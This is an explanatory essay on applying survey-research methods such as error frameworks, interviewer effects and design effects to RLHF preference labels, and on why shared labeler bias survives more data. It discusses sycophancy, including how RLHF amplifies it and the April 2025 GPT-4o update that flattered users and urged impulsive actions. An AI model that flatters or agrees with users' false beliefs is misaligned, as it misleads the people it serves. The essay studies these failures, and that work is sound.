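# What survey research teaches about specifying and auditing human feedback guidelines

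## From human judgments to training data

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. A paid worker reads two answers a model wrote to the same request and records which is better. The company then uses many thousands of these records to train the model to write more answers like the preferred ones. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The worker is called a labeler, the written instructions on what to judge and how are called the guideline, and each recorded choice is called a preference label.

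Survey researchers, content analysts and test scorers have spent decades on a closely related problem. The mark an essay receives depends partly on the essay and partly on who marked it, how the marking instructions were worded and how closely the marking was supervised. These fields have developed many quality controls in response. Some of them cancel out careless mistakes or make people agree more with one another, but don't reduce a bias that everyone shares. Anyone who pays for labels needs to know which controls also reduce shared bias.

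### One comparison from start to finish

InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built before ChatGPT, remains a standard worked example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and includes long extracts from the guideline. In one of the guideline's examples, a user pastes in an email and asks for a polite reply. Suppose the email is an invitation and the model produces two drafts. Draft A declines warmly and offers next weekend instead. Draft B is stiffer: it thanks the sender and leaves the answer for the user to fill in. Under the guideline, an output should not add context that the user never supplied, and the guideline's own example is an invented promise about next weekend. A labeler who follows the guideline therefore picks B, even if A reads better.

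Under the guideline, outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless, but these goals can conflict. Labelers should usually prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, unless one output is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not a high-stakes one such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they should ask which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant. OpenAI used this version for its final evaluations, but it had told labelers to put helpfulness first when collecting the training labels. If one output was more helpful and the other more truthful, the pair could therefore get opposite labels in training and evaluation without any labeler making a mistake.

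The labelers ranked four to nine outputs at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per request. The pairs from one request are not independent, since they all come from one person in one sitting. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the model trained on them overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed the pairs from each request together instead. About 40 contractors, hired through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, did the labeling. To save money, OpenAI had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each. When more than one labeled the same comparison, they agreed about 73% of the time.

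The labels go into a reward model, a second model that reads a request and an output and returns a single number, the score. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, derives from a simple idea. Each output has a hidden strength, and A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Taking the score r to be the logarithm of the strength gives

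P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. In this model, the chance that a labeler prefers A depends only on A's score minus B's, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A leads by one point, 88% when it leads by two and 95% when it leads by three.

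Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected). If the model scores draft B one point above draft A, the penalty is 0.31 when the labeler chose B and 1.31 when the labeler chose A. In the second case, training raises A's score relative to B's. Many companies let labelers rate how strongly they prefer an output on a five- or eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that teams commonly reduce these ratings to a win or loss before training.

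The last stage runs without labelers. The main model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the main model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The team can then collect new comparisons of the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle.

The formula has no term for the labeler or the guideline. It allows for chance, because the weaker output sometimes wins, but any consistent bias in the labels ends up in the scores. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) list three conditions for the scores to mean what a company wants them to mean: people have preferences about the outputs, the task captures those preferences, and pooling the answers recovers the signal when people disagree. They think these conditions hold reasonably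 well where one output is plainly better, and much less well for questions of value. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of one group of labelers, as shaped by the instructions, the paid setting and the employer. It also follows the researchers' own preferences, since they wrote the guideline and settled edge cases in a shared chat room.

The commercial version has grown more elaborate. Lambert describes contracts between AI companies and data vendors, where about half a million dollars counts as small. The two sides first agree on a guideline that covers many corner cases and priorities. The labels then arrive in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The early batches are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones.

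### Where companies still use human labels

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. For mathematics and programming, developers increasingly base rewards on software checks, such as comparing an answer with a known solution. Lambert calls this the newest type of training that follows the initial stage on raw text, and says human preferences are used mainly where quality is hard to specify, as with style and tone. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer alternative for open-ended tasks as well. Developers break quality down into written criteria, an AI judge assesses each one, and a program combines the results into a reward, which therefore depends heavily on the judge.

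AI has replaced people more in some tasks than in others. According to Lambert's 2026 course slides, machine-written text has largely displaced human writing for example answers. Academic studies find that AI-generated preference labels perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. AI judges do much of the scoring in evaluations, while people still create the underlying tests and reference answers. Lambert writes that people also remain essential at the frontier of what models can do.

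Only the companies know how much human data goes into their newest models. As of 2026, Lambert could find no openly released model that came with all of its human preference data and the methods behind it. Outside researchers therefore have to study labeling mostly on academic datasets and on older projects that companies chose to describe, which limits the evidence. Still, the work left to people tends to involve judgments that no program can check, where survey research has the most to offer.

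### Total survey error, applied to labels

Survey researchers use a framework called total survey error to classify the ways a result can go wrong. It divides them into measurement and representation. Measurement covers whether the question captures the concept and whether the recorded answer is accurate. Representation covers whether the list researchers draw people from is complete, whom they select, and who takes part. A survey can fail on either alone. *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024) gives the example of a health insurance survey that hands out invitations in doctors' waiting rooms. Even if every answer were true, the estimate of how many people have insurance would be too high.

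In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) apply the framework to labeling roughly as follows.

| Branch | Concept | In a survey | In labeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Accuracy | Is the answer correct and reliable? | Is the label correct? |
| Measurement | Validity | Does the question measure the concept? | Does the label reflect the concept? |
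| Measurement | Measurement error | Effects of the interviewer | Effects of the labeler |
| Representation | Coverage | People missing from the list | Labelers missing from the pool; items missing from the data |
| Representation | Sampling | Which people to select | Which labelers to employ; which items to label |

The lower rows hold two entries each for labeling because a labeling project samples both labelers and the items they judge. Broadening either sample does not make up for gaps in the other. For example, a diverse pool of labelers does not help with requests that never enter the data.

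The 2024 paper argues that labeling is similar to answering a survey. A labeling screen looks much like a web survey, with a prompt and a set of answer choices, and both kinds of project need accurate answers from a suitable range of people. To explain accuracy, the paper borrows a four-step account of how people answer questions, in which a respondent has to understand the question, search memory, form a judgment and fit that judgment to the choices offered. A labeler comparing the two email drafts goes through similar steps, and each can go wrong. They may misread "helpful", forget the rule about invented context, weigh warmth against accuracy too hastily, or find that the scale has no option for "both are bad".

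The paper raises the risk of selection bias among labelers, which arises when the same trait affects both who takes the job and what they record. For example, a cyclist who resents cars in bike lanes may be more willing to label photographs of possible violations, and also more likely to see a violation in them. According to the paper, this bias is likely to affect preference labels more than factual ones, because they depend more on opinion.

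Eckman, Plank and Kreuter based much of this on analogy with surveys. They present many of their claims about labels as hypotheses and repeatedly say they know of little or no research on a point, although experiments on task design have since tested some of these claims. Surveys and labeling projects also have different goals. A survey estimates a quantity in a population, such as the share of adults without insurance. A labeling project aims to produce a model that predicts labels for unlabeled material, so it may deliberately over-represent rare cases. The 2026 course adds that expertise matters more than representativeness for specialist tasks. A random sample of adults would be poor judges of answers about tax law. The framework is therefore useful as a list of places to look for error, but it does not determine whose judgment a company ought to want.

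### Respondent, coder or interviewer

Older research offers three people with whom to compare a labeler, and each comparison brings its own methods and assumptions.

Like survey respondents, labelers give personal judgments, often formed on the spot. But a respondent usually reports something about themselves. If someone watched three hours of television a day last week but reports two, the true value, three, is a fact about that person. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that in labeling, the true value is normally a fact about the item. Two respondents who report different viewing hours may therefore both be right, but if two labelers disagree about whether a summary contains an invented fact, at least one of them is wrong.

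That distinction is less clear for some tasks. One labeler may consistently find "You're being ridiculous" offensive while another consistently does not. Chew and colleagues allow for this in a second version of their model, where each labeler has their own true value for each item, consisting of a common reading plus a stable personal departure from it. Unlike a survey respondent, a labeler also has a guideline telling them what to prefer.

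That makes the labeler look more like a coder in content analysis, who sorts newspaper articles, for example, into categories under a codebook. The codebook defines each category in advance, so coders should be interchangeable, and a disagreement indicates a mistake or an unclear rule. The part of the InstructGPT guideline about invented context works this way. The comparison no longer holds when labelers are asked which output they would rather receive, since a codebook can't answer a question about the coder's own taste, or when they are advised at the end to use their best judgment. A preference guideline mixes rules with requests for opinion, often in the same paragraph, and the recorded label does not show which of the two produced it.

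The interviewer is in some ways the most useful comparison for a labeler. One interviewer handles many respondents, so a habit of tone or a way of probing can affect all of their records. A labeler likewise handles many items. If the InstructGPT contractors had shared the roughly 33,000 training prompts for the reward model equally, each would have ranked responses to more than 800. Survey researchers have methods for measuring how far such habits spread, and these methods apply to labelers with little change. The interpretation carries over less easily, because an interviewer records a respondent's answer, which a better interviewer could have obtained, while a labeler gives their own. Removing everything personal from a preference label may therefore remove part of what the company paid for.

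### Error, reliability and validity

Chew and colleagues write a label as a sum, which helps to keep the kinds of error apart:

label = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

The term μ_j is the true value of item j, and β_j is error caused by the item itself, for example by an ambiguous sentence. The term ρ_i is labeler i's consistent tendency across items, and σ_ijt is the noise on occasion t.

Random error varies from label to label without a consistent direction. A labeler may know that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, yet mark the claim true in the morning and false when tired. Averaging reduces this error. If three labelers each make a mistake one time in ten, independently, their majority vote is wrong less than 3% of the time.

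Systematic bias pushes labels in the same direction. Chew and colleagues imagine a labeler without medical knowledge who rejects a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures, then rejects it again on a second reading. More labels from that person would only repeat the error. Labelers who know more medicine would at least expose it.

That check also fails when most labelers have the same leaning. Suppose nearly everyone prefers draft A for its warmth and overlooks the invented promise about next weekend. Their labels agree, so comparing them reveals nothing. This is shared bias. In the equation, μ_j and β_j both depend only on the item, so every labeler's answer contains the same sum of the two, and comparing labelers can't separate them. Chew and colleagues face this problem in their main application, where they take the consensus label as the true one. This is common practice and reasonable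 for studying disagreement, but it treats any error the whole group makes as correct.

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent measurements agree. In classical test theory, it is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences. If the scores for a set of outputs have a variance of 10, and true differences between the outputs account for 8, the reliability is 0.8. Researchers can rarely observe the true differences, so they estimate this share from how well labels agree. A bias shared across labels can therefore be mistaken for a true difference.

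Validity is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Ghafouri and colleagues use the word "helpful" to show how a measurement can be reliable without being valid. One labeler takes the word to mean informative, and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Either may answer consistently month after month while measuring something other than what the company intended. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adapts total survey error into a framework for AI evaluation called *total evaluation error*. The framework covers only reliability, because checking correctness requires reference data from outside the process. For the two email drafts, that reference might be the user who asked for the reply and knows whether next weekend is free.

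## Why systematic labeler bias survives more data

A company that doubts its preference labels can pay for more of them. More labels reduce random error but not systematic bias.

### Noise and bias in one comparison

Suppose a model writes a short answer and a long answer to the same question, and the short one is better by 0.5 points on the Bradley-Terry scale. An unbiased labeler picks the short answer with probability σ(0.5), or 0.62.

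Now suppose labelers sometimes click the wrong button, which reverses 20% of the labels at random. The short answer's probability of winning falls from 0.62 to 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × 0.38 = 0.57, which is still above 50%. Randomly reversing a share f of the labels multiplies the distance from 50% by 1 − 2f, so random reversals can put the worse answer ahead only if they affect more than half of all labels.

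Suppose instead that the labelers never slip but like long answers, so that length adds 0.8 points to an answer's appeal. The short answer, which is the better one, now wins with probability σ(0.5 − 0.8) = 0.43. The table gives the chance that a majority vote picks it.

| Independent labels | No error | 20% reversed at random | Length adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 57% | 43% |
| 11 | 80% | 69% | 31% |
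| 101 | 99% | 93% | 7% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | under 0.01% |

Collecting more labels corrects the result in the noisy project but increases confidence in the wrong result in the biased one. Agreement between labelers doesn't distinguish the two projects, because any two labelers agree 51% of the time in both. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly puts the short answer 0.30 points ahead in the noisy project and 0.30 points behind in the biased one.

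The bias can change the result even if only some labelers have it. If some labelers add 0.8 for length and the rest add nothing, the long answer wins a large vote once the first group supplies more than about 62% of the labels. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), which studies whether stress changes labelers' choices, gives the general rule. If the chance of preferring an answer shifts by δ for a share f of the labels, the average chance shifts by f × δ, however many labels the company collects.

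### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the reinforcement learning stage does to a bias in the reward model's scores. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal solution is

π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to request x, r is the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

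Random error in the labels slows the model's improvement, while the length bias reverses it. If the starting model writes the short and the long answer equally often, then with β = 5, training on the noisy labels raises the share of short answers to 81%, and training on the biased labels cuts it to 18%. With β = 10, the shares are 95% and 5%.

Small biases grow in the same way. In an illustration by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a bias moves labelers from 50% to 53% in favor of one answer, producing a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 10, that gap multiplies the odds of the favored answer by 3.3.

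Some developers skip this training and use best-of-N, in which the model writes N answers and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The bias grows here too. If the model writes long answers half the time and the reward model always scores them higher than short ones, a short answer is picked only when all N are short. With four answers, that happens about 6% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues mainly study sycophancy, which they define as agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They prove that training increases sycophancy exactly when agreement has a positive covariance with the exponential weight e^(βr) across the starting model's answers, where r is an answer's reward score and β is how strongly training optimizes for that score. When β is small, sycophancy increases if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. When β is large,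 the highest scores dominate, so a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can increase sycophancy even if correcting answers score higher on average. If the starting model almost never agrees with the false belief, training has little agreement to amplify.

They then trace the reward gap back to the labels, where only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can create it. They average, over all such pairs, the log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing answer. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the labelers' preferences correctly, agreeing answers earn the higher average reward exactly when this average is positive. If the formula fits only roughly, the average has to exceed a margin that depends on the misfit.

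Counting the pairs in which most labelers prefer the agreeing answer can mislead, because the statistic averages log-odds. Suppose labelers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth. The average log-odds is then −0.11, so the reward favors correction.

The proofs assume unlimited preference data, so there is no sampling error for more labels to remove. Shapira and colleagues also tested the prediction on publicly available reward models, using factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection produced more sycophancy as N grew, and on the others it produced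 less.

### Biases measured in preference data

The figures of 0.5 and 0.8 above are invented, but an experiment with practicing attorneys produced similar ones. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had an AI model write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and attorneys compared them in pairs. The better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs, so it was unclear whether the attorneys were responding to quality or length. The researchers then had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the better one, and collected 300 new judgments from 12 of the same attorneys.

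The attorneys originally preferred the better document 70.3% of the time, but only 43.7% of the time once it was the shorter of the two. If quality and length add up on the Bradley-Terry scale, these percentages imply about 0.30 points for quality and 0.56 for length. These estimates are rough because the 95% interval for the drop runs from 11 to 41 percentage points. Yang and colleagues also warn that a longer document may contain more useful analysis, in which case part of the 0.56 is not bias.

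Padding seems to appeal to people much less. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the exaggerated features had a slight negative correlation with human choices (−0.12) and a clear positive one with a reward model's choices (+0.36).

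The researchers suspect that reward models exaggerate small skews in their training labels. When only one of two answers in that data used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, and for jargon the figure was 54.4%. So the reward model can add its own error to the labelers' errors.

The link between length and preference varies across other measurements, so a company can't assume a standard length bonus and subtract it everywhere. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), preferred answers were only slightly longer, averaging 956 characters against 940. In the clinical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning answers were systematically longer, and preference was negatively associated with safety-critical quality.

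*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence on whether labelers reward agreement with the user. The study used GPT-4 to compare answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, across 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of labelers' choices from the AI company Anthropic. A regression estimated each feature's effect on those choices with the others held fixed. No feature changed the chance that labelers preferred an answer by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, but labelers also rewarded truthfulness.

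A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), covers more data and separates deserved agreement from undeserved. It used an AI grader to rate how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim was valid. The table gives the share of comparisons where the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share where it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

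| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Labelers asked to imagine they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Labelers in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In the first two datasets, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the comparisons where the answers differed on this score. Much of this preference is harmless, because an answer should agree with a valid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account in which human feedback teaches models to flatter. The bias depends on who chooses, what they see and what they are asked to do, so a company can influence it. Comparing the datasets can't isolate any one of these causes, because the datasets also differ in their requests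 and in the models that answered.

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) is older but still the main measurement of how confident tone affects labelers. It used hidden instructions to make models answer either assertively or cautiously. Labelers, who were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. Labelers found fewer errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, while the researchers found more. Excluding refusals, labelers marked factual errors in 2.2% of assertive answers and 7.1% of cautious ones, compared with 24.6% and 12.5% in the researchers' subset.

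A separate group's ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, although better answers may simply sound more assertive. Inattention probably does not explain the missed errors, because labelers in an earlier experiment in the same study correctly marked down an answer to the wrong question over 97% of the time. The French government's *compar:IA* (2026), a public site for comparing models, lists confident style among the possible biases in its data but does not measure it.

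### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it believed these changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

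The case provides little evidence about paid labelers, although commentators often cite it as a failure of human feedback in general. OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings. It did not mention labelers or explain what the primary signal consisted of. If that signal drew on labelers' judgments, they were helping to restrain the flattery; otherwise, the case is no evidence about them either way.

There is reason to expect users to be more biased than labelers, because a user who rates a reply to their own message may share the mistaken belief that the reply affirms. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that feedback from the person who wrote the request produces more sycophancy than feedback from an independent labeler. The Chatbot Arena result for invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the overall result for HH-RLHF, where labelers only imagined being the user, fits less well.

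The checks before launch had the same weakness as the new reward. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead based on the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so there were plenty of potential raters. A larger trial scored in the same way would only have measured more precisely how much users liked the update.

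### Can better models or more data absorb the error?

One reply is that the standard formula is too simple. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a version that gives each labeler a reliability number, which multiplies the reward gap. Labelers with high numbers follow the reward closely, while those with low numbers choose almost at random.

Noise models of this kind correct random errors well. If a company knows that 20% of its labels are random reversals, it can recover the true preference from the observed 0.57, since (0.573 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.62. The same correction makes the length-biased labels worse, lowering 0.43 to 0.38 and widening the wrong reward gap from −0.30 to −0.51. Positive reliability numbers have the same limit, because they change the size of a preference but never its direction.

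A model with a separate term for length could fix the problem in the example. But estimating that term requires data in which length and quality vary independently, which the attorneys' original comparisons did not provide, and someone has to decide that the preference for length is an error. Corrections can also go wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that existing corrections for length often overcorrect. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses, average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but for the bias toward agreeing with the user, disagreement with the majority rose from 40.6% to 44.4%.

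The other reply is that scale will help. *WorldPM* (2025) trained preference models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons from public forums. The models kept getting better at spotting deceptive features as data and model size grew, but their performance on subjective preferences showed no such trend. Scale may therefore reduce the errors that reward models add themselves, such as treating list formatting as a sign of quality. It may also help when some labels are free of the bias and the model can learn when to follow them. But if every labeler adds 0.8 for length, no such labels exist, and a model that predicts the labels perfectly still scores the better answer 0.30 points below the other.

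## How much of a label depends on the labeler

Labelers rarely share a bias to exactly the same degree. One may raise a score a lot for length and another very little. Survey researchers have long studied the same problem in interviewers. *Interviewer Effects in the European Social Survey* (Beullens and Loosveldt, 2016) recounts that in 1929 Rice noticed interviewers interpreting the situation of homeless people through their own frameworks. Survey researchers have since developed a standard way to measure how much an answer depends on who recorded it.

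### The intraclass correlation and the design effect

Suppose 40 labelers rate outputs for politeness on a numerical scale. The simplest model writes labeler i's rating of output j as

y_ij = μ + b_i + e_ij

Here μ is the overall average, b_i is how far labeler i tends to depart from it, and e_ij is everything else, including real differences between outputs. The intraclass correlation, written ρ, is the share of the variance that comes from the labelers:

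ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_e²)

If ρ is 0.05, labelers account for 5% of the variance. That sounds negligible, but a labeler's departure repeats in every rating they give. When J labelers give m ratings each, the variance of the overall average is σ_b²/J + σ_e²/(Jm). Asking the same people for more ratings shrinks only the second term. Dividing this variance by the variance of an equal number of independent ratings gives the design effect:

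design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

*The anchoring method* (Elliott, West and colleagues, 2022) gives 35 interviews per interviewer and a ρ of 0.03 as typical survey values, which roughly double the variance of an average. With 25 interviews each and a ρ of 0.05, the variance is multiplied by 2.2, a factor called the design effect. Labelers handle far more cases than interviewers, and at 500 ratings each, a ρ of 0.05 gives a design effect of about 26. The table shows how much this reduces the amount of information, with ρ held at 0.05.

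| Labelers | Ratings each | Total ratings | Design effect | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 2.2 | 455 |
| 40 | 500 | 20,000 | 26 | 770 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 51 | 785 |
| 80 | 250 | 20,000 | 13 | 1,490 |
| 400 | 50 | 20,000 | 3.5 | 5,800 |

Doubling the number of ratings from the same 40 people adds almost no information, because 40 labelers can never provide more information than 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent ratings would. Spreading the same 20,000 ratings over 400 people gives more than seven times as much information.

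Analysts often ignore interviewer effects. Beullens and Loosveldt searched 221 journal articles from 2013 that used the European Social Survey and found none that discussed them.

### Which results lose precision

The figure of 770 applies to overall tendencies, such as the average politeness rating, the share of outputs that labelers mark as unsafe, or how often they choose the longer answer, but not to every number a company might calculate from the same labels.

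Suppose each of the 40 labelers rates equal numbers of outputs from two models. A generous labeler raises both models' averages by the same amount, which doesn't affect the difference between them. If 20 labelers rate one model and 20 rate the second, differences in generosity don't cancel, and the full design effect applies. The same problem arises when a company compares this year's ratings with last year's after replacing its labelers.

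A reward model learns which outputs are better mostly from contrasts between outputs, where labelers' general tendencies matter less, so the design effect also doesn't mean that it has learned this from only 770 ratings. Beullens and Loosveldt found something similar for relationships between survey answers. They ran regressions on 50 pairs of questions in each of 150 national surveys, with and without allowing for differences between interviewers. In Ukraine, allowing for these differences raised the variance of the slopes by 17%. Ukraine's intraclass correlations of 0.21 to 0.26 would roughly quadruple the variance of a simple average at the survey's overall workload of about 14 interviews per interviewer.

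Ignoring interviewers also made the slopes too steep. When the analysis compared only respondents who had the same interviewer, the average strength of the relationships fell in every country, including by 37% in Kosovo. Slopes come out too steep when some interviewers collect high answers to both questions and others collect low answers to both. In the same way, if some labelers rate both confidence and accuracy generously, confident answers will look more accurate than they are.

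### Typical values

Intraclass correlations in surveys are usually small. *The Past, Present, and Future of Research on Interviewer Effects* (Olson, Smyth and colleagues, 2020) gives a range from 0.001 to 0.20 and beyond, with medians typically below 0.02. But the design effect can still be large when interviewers have large workloads. Elliott and colleagues cite design effects of 10 or more for state-level averages in a US telephone health survey.

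In the European Social Survey, the intra-interviewer correlation, which measures how similar the answers collected by the same interviewer are, depends a lot on the organization doing the work. Beullens and Loosveldt averaged this correlation over 48 questions for each country and round. The average was 0.02 in Finland in all six rounds and never fell below 0.21 in Ukraine. In Spain it fell from 0.15 in the first round to 0.05 in the sixth, and in the Czech Republic it rose from 0.04 in one round to 0.26 in the next.

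Interviewer effects may also depend on the type of question. *Detecting and understanding interviewer effects on survey data* (Brunton-Smith, Sturgis and Leckie) cites several studies that found larger effects on attitudes than on demographic facts. Preference labels are closer to attitudes, so labeler effects might be larger too. But *Measuring and Explaining Interviewer Effects in Centralized Telephone Surveys* (Groves and Magilavy, 1986) found little difference between factual and attitudinal questions across nine surveys. The 0.05 in the example is therefore plausible for labeling, but a project should estimate its own value.

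Small teams make that difficult. Groves and Magilavy found that estimates were unstable with the 30 to 40 interviewers that most of their surveys used, so they questioned the conclusions of earlier studies. If 35 interviewers conduct 25 interviews each and the estimated ρ is 0.01, the 95% interval under the simple model above runs from zero to about 0.04, so the design effect could be anywhere from 1 to 2.

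Labeling projects have an advantage here because each labeler gives so many ratings. With 40 labelers, 500 ratings each and an estimate of 0.05, the interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.08. That is enough to show that labelers differ, but the design effect could be anywhere from 18 to 41.

All these figures mix several kinds of influence. *Explaining Interviewer Effects* (West and Blom, 2017) reviews research on how interviewers affect who gets onto the survey's list, who agrees to take part, what they answer and how the answers are processed. An interviewer who persuades only friendly people to take part will collect friendly answers without changing how anyone answers.

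### Why the assignment has to be random

The formula for ρ attributes every consistent difference between labelers to the labelers themselves, which is justified only if they receive comparable work. Suppose one labeler gets mostly requests for detailed explanations, where longer answers are better, and another gets mostly yes-or-no questions. The first will choose longer answers more often even if the two have identical tastes.

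Survey researchers separate the effect of interviewers from differences between respondents by giving each interviewer a random share of the cases, a design called interpenetrated assignment. If interviewers' results then differ by more than chance would produce, the excess reflects the interviewers. National in-person surveys rarely do this, because interviewers would have to travel all over the country. Some instead randomize assignments within small areas, or have different interviewers question the same respondents.

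The European Social Survey did not assign interviewers at random, so some of its high correlations could reflect differences between neighborhoods. Beullens and Loosveldt checked this by adjusting for region and population density. The adjustment removed 24–39% of the interviewer variance in Belgium, where the correlations were low, but only 2–4% in Russia, where they were around 0.2. Broad regional differences are therefore an unlikely explanation for the Russian figures, though differences between neighborhoods in the same region could still contribute.

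Random assignment is much easier in labeling, since software can send any item to any labeler, and the same item to several. But companies often have reasons not to use it. They send medical questions to people with medical training, or let labelers pick tasks from a list. A company that assigns items by expertise can still randomize among the labelers qualified for each type of item.

Randomization can also fail after it has begun. Elliott and colleagues note that this happens in surveys when interviewers differ in which people they persuade to respond, or when managers give difficult respondents to experienced interviewers. The same can happen in labeling when labelers can skip items, or when a rule sends hard items to senior staff. A project that allows skipping should at least record which labeler skipped which items.

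### The anchoring method

When respondents were not assigned to interviewers at random, Elliott and colleagues propose using a second variable, called the anchor, that interviewers are unlikely to influence, such as the respondent's age. If one interviewer's respondents report worse health than others and are also unusually old, part of the difference in health probably comes from who that interviewer called.

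The method models the anchor y₁ and the answer of interest y₂ together:

y₁ = μ₁ + e₁

y₂ = μ₂ + b_i + e₂

Only the second equation includes an interviewer effect, b_i. The two residuals, e₁ and e₂, may be correlated, which lets the model use the anchor to account for existing differences among respondents. The interviewer effect is whatever remains consistent across an interviewer's cases.

Elliott and colleagues applied this to people's ratings of their own health in the American health survey. Its telephone interviewers work different shifts, and older people are more likely to answer during the day. The researchers combined age, sex, race and college education into a single anchor, then calculated how much interviewers inflated the variance of the average health rating in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia.

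| Method | Mean inflation | Highest | Share of states where the estimate fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 2.06 | 8.45 | – |
| Ordinary regression adjustment | 1.85 | 4.17 | 61% |
| Anchoring | 1.51 | 3.72 | 88% |

A value of 1 would mean no inflation, so anchoring removed about half of the apparent effect. The true values are unknown, and a lower estimate isn't necessarily better, but the method did improve estimates in simulations.

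An anchor for labeling could use properties of the request that software records before anyone judges it, such as its topic, language and length. The anchor must predict the labels well, and the labeler must not influence it. These conditions can conflict. A labeler's own rating of a request's difficulty would probably predict the label better than the topic would, but that rating depends on the labeler.

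The method also assumes normally distributed measurements, but a preference label is a choice between two options. Elliott and colleagues suggest extensions for two-option answers but note that standard software can't fit them. They add that anchoring is no substitute for random assignment, which also balances differences that nobody recorded.

### What changes in paired comparisons

So far the examples have mostly used ratings, where labelers can differ in severity, the tendency to score lower than others do on the same material. Comparing two outputs removes this difference. Suppose labeler i values an output at

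q + s_i + w_i × length

where q is the output's quality, s_i is the labeler's general generosity or severity, and w_i is the weight they give to length. The labeler prefers A to B according to the difference between the two values:

(q_A − q_B) + w_i × (length_A − length_B)

The severity term s_i cancels out, so models that correct for rater severity have nothing to correct in a single comparison. The weight on length remains, as do the weights on any other feature that differs between the outputs, such as tone or caution. A labeler may also favor the output on the left of the screen.

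A company can estimate these weights by adding them to the Bradley-Terry formula. If L and R are the outputs on the left and right, then

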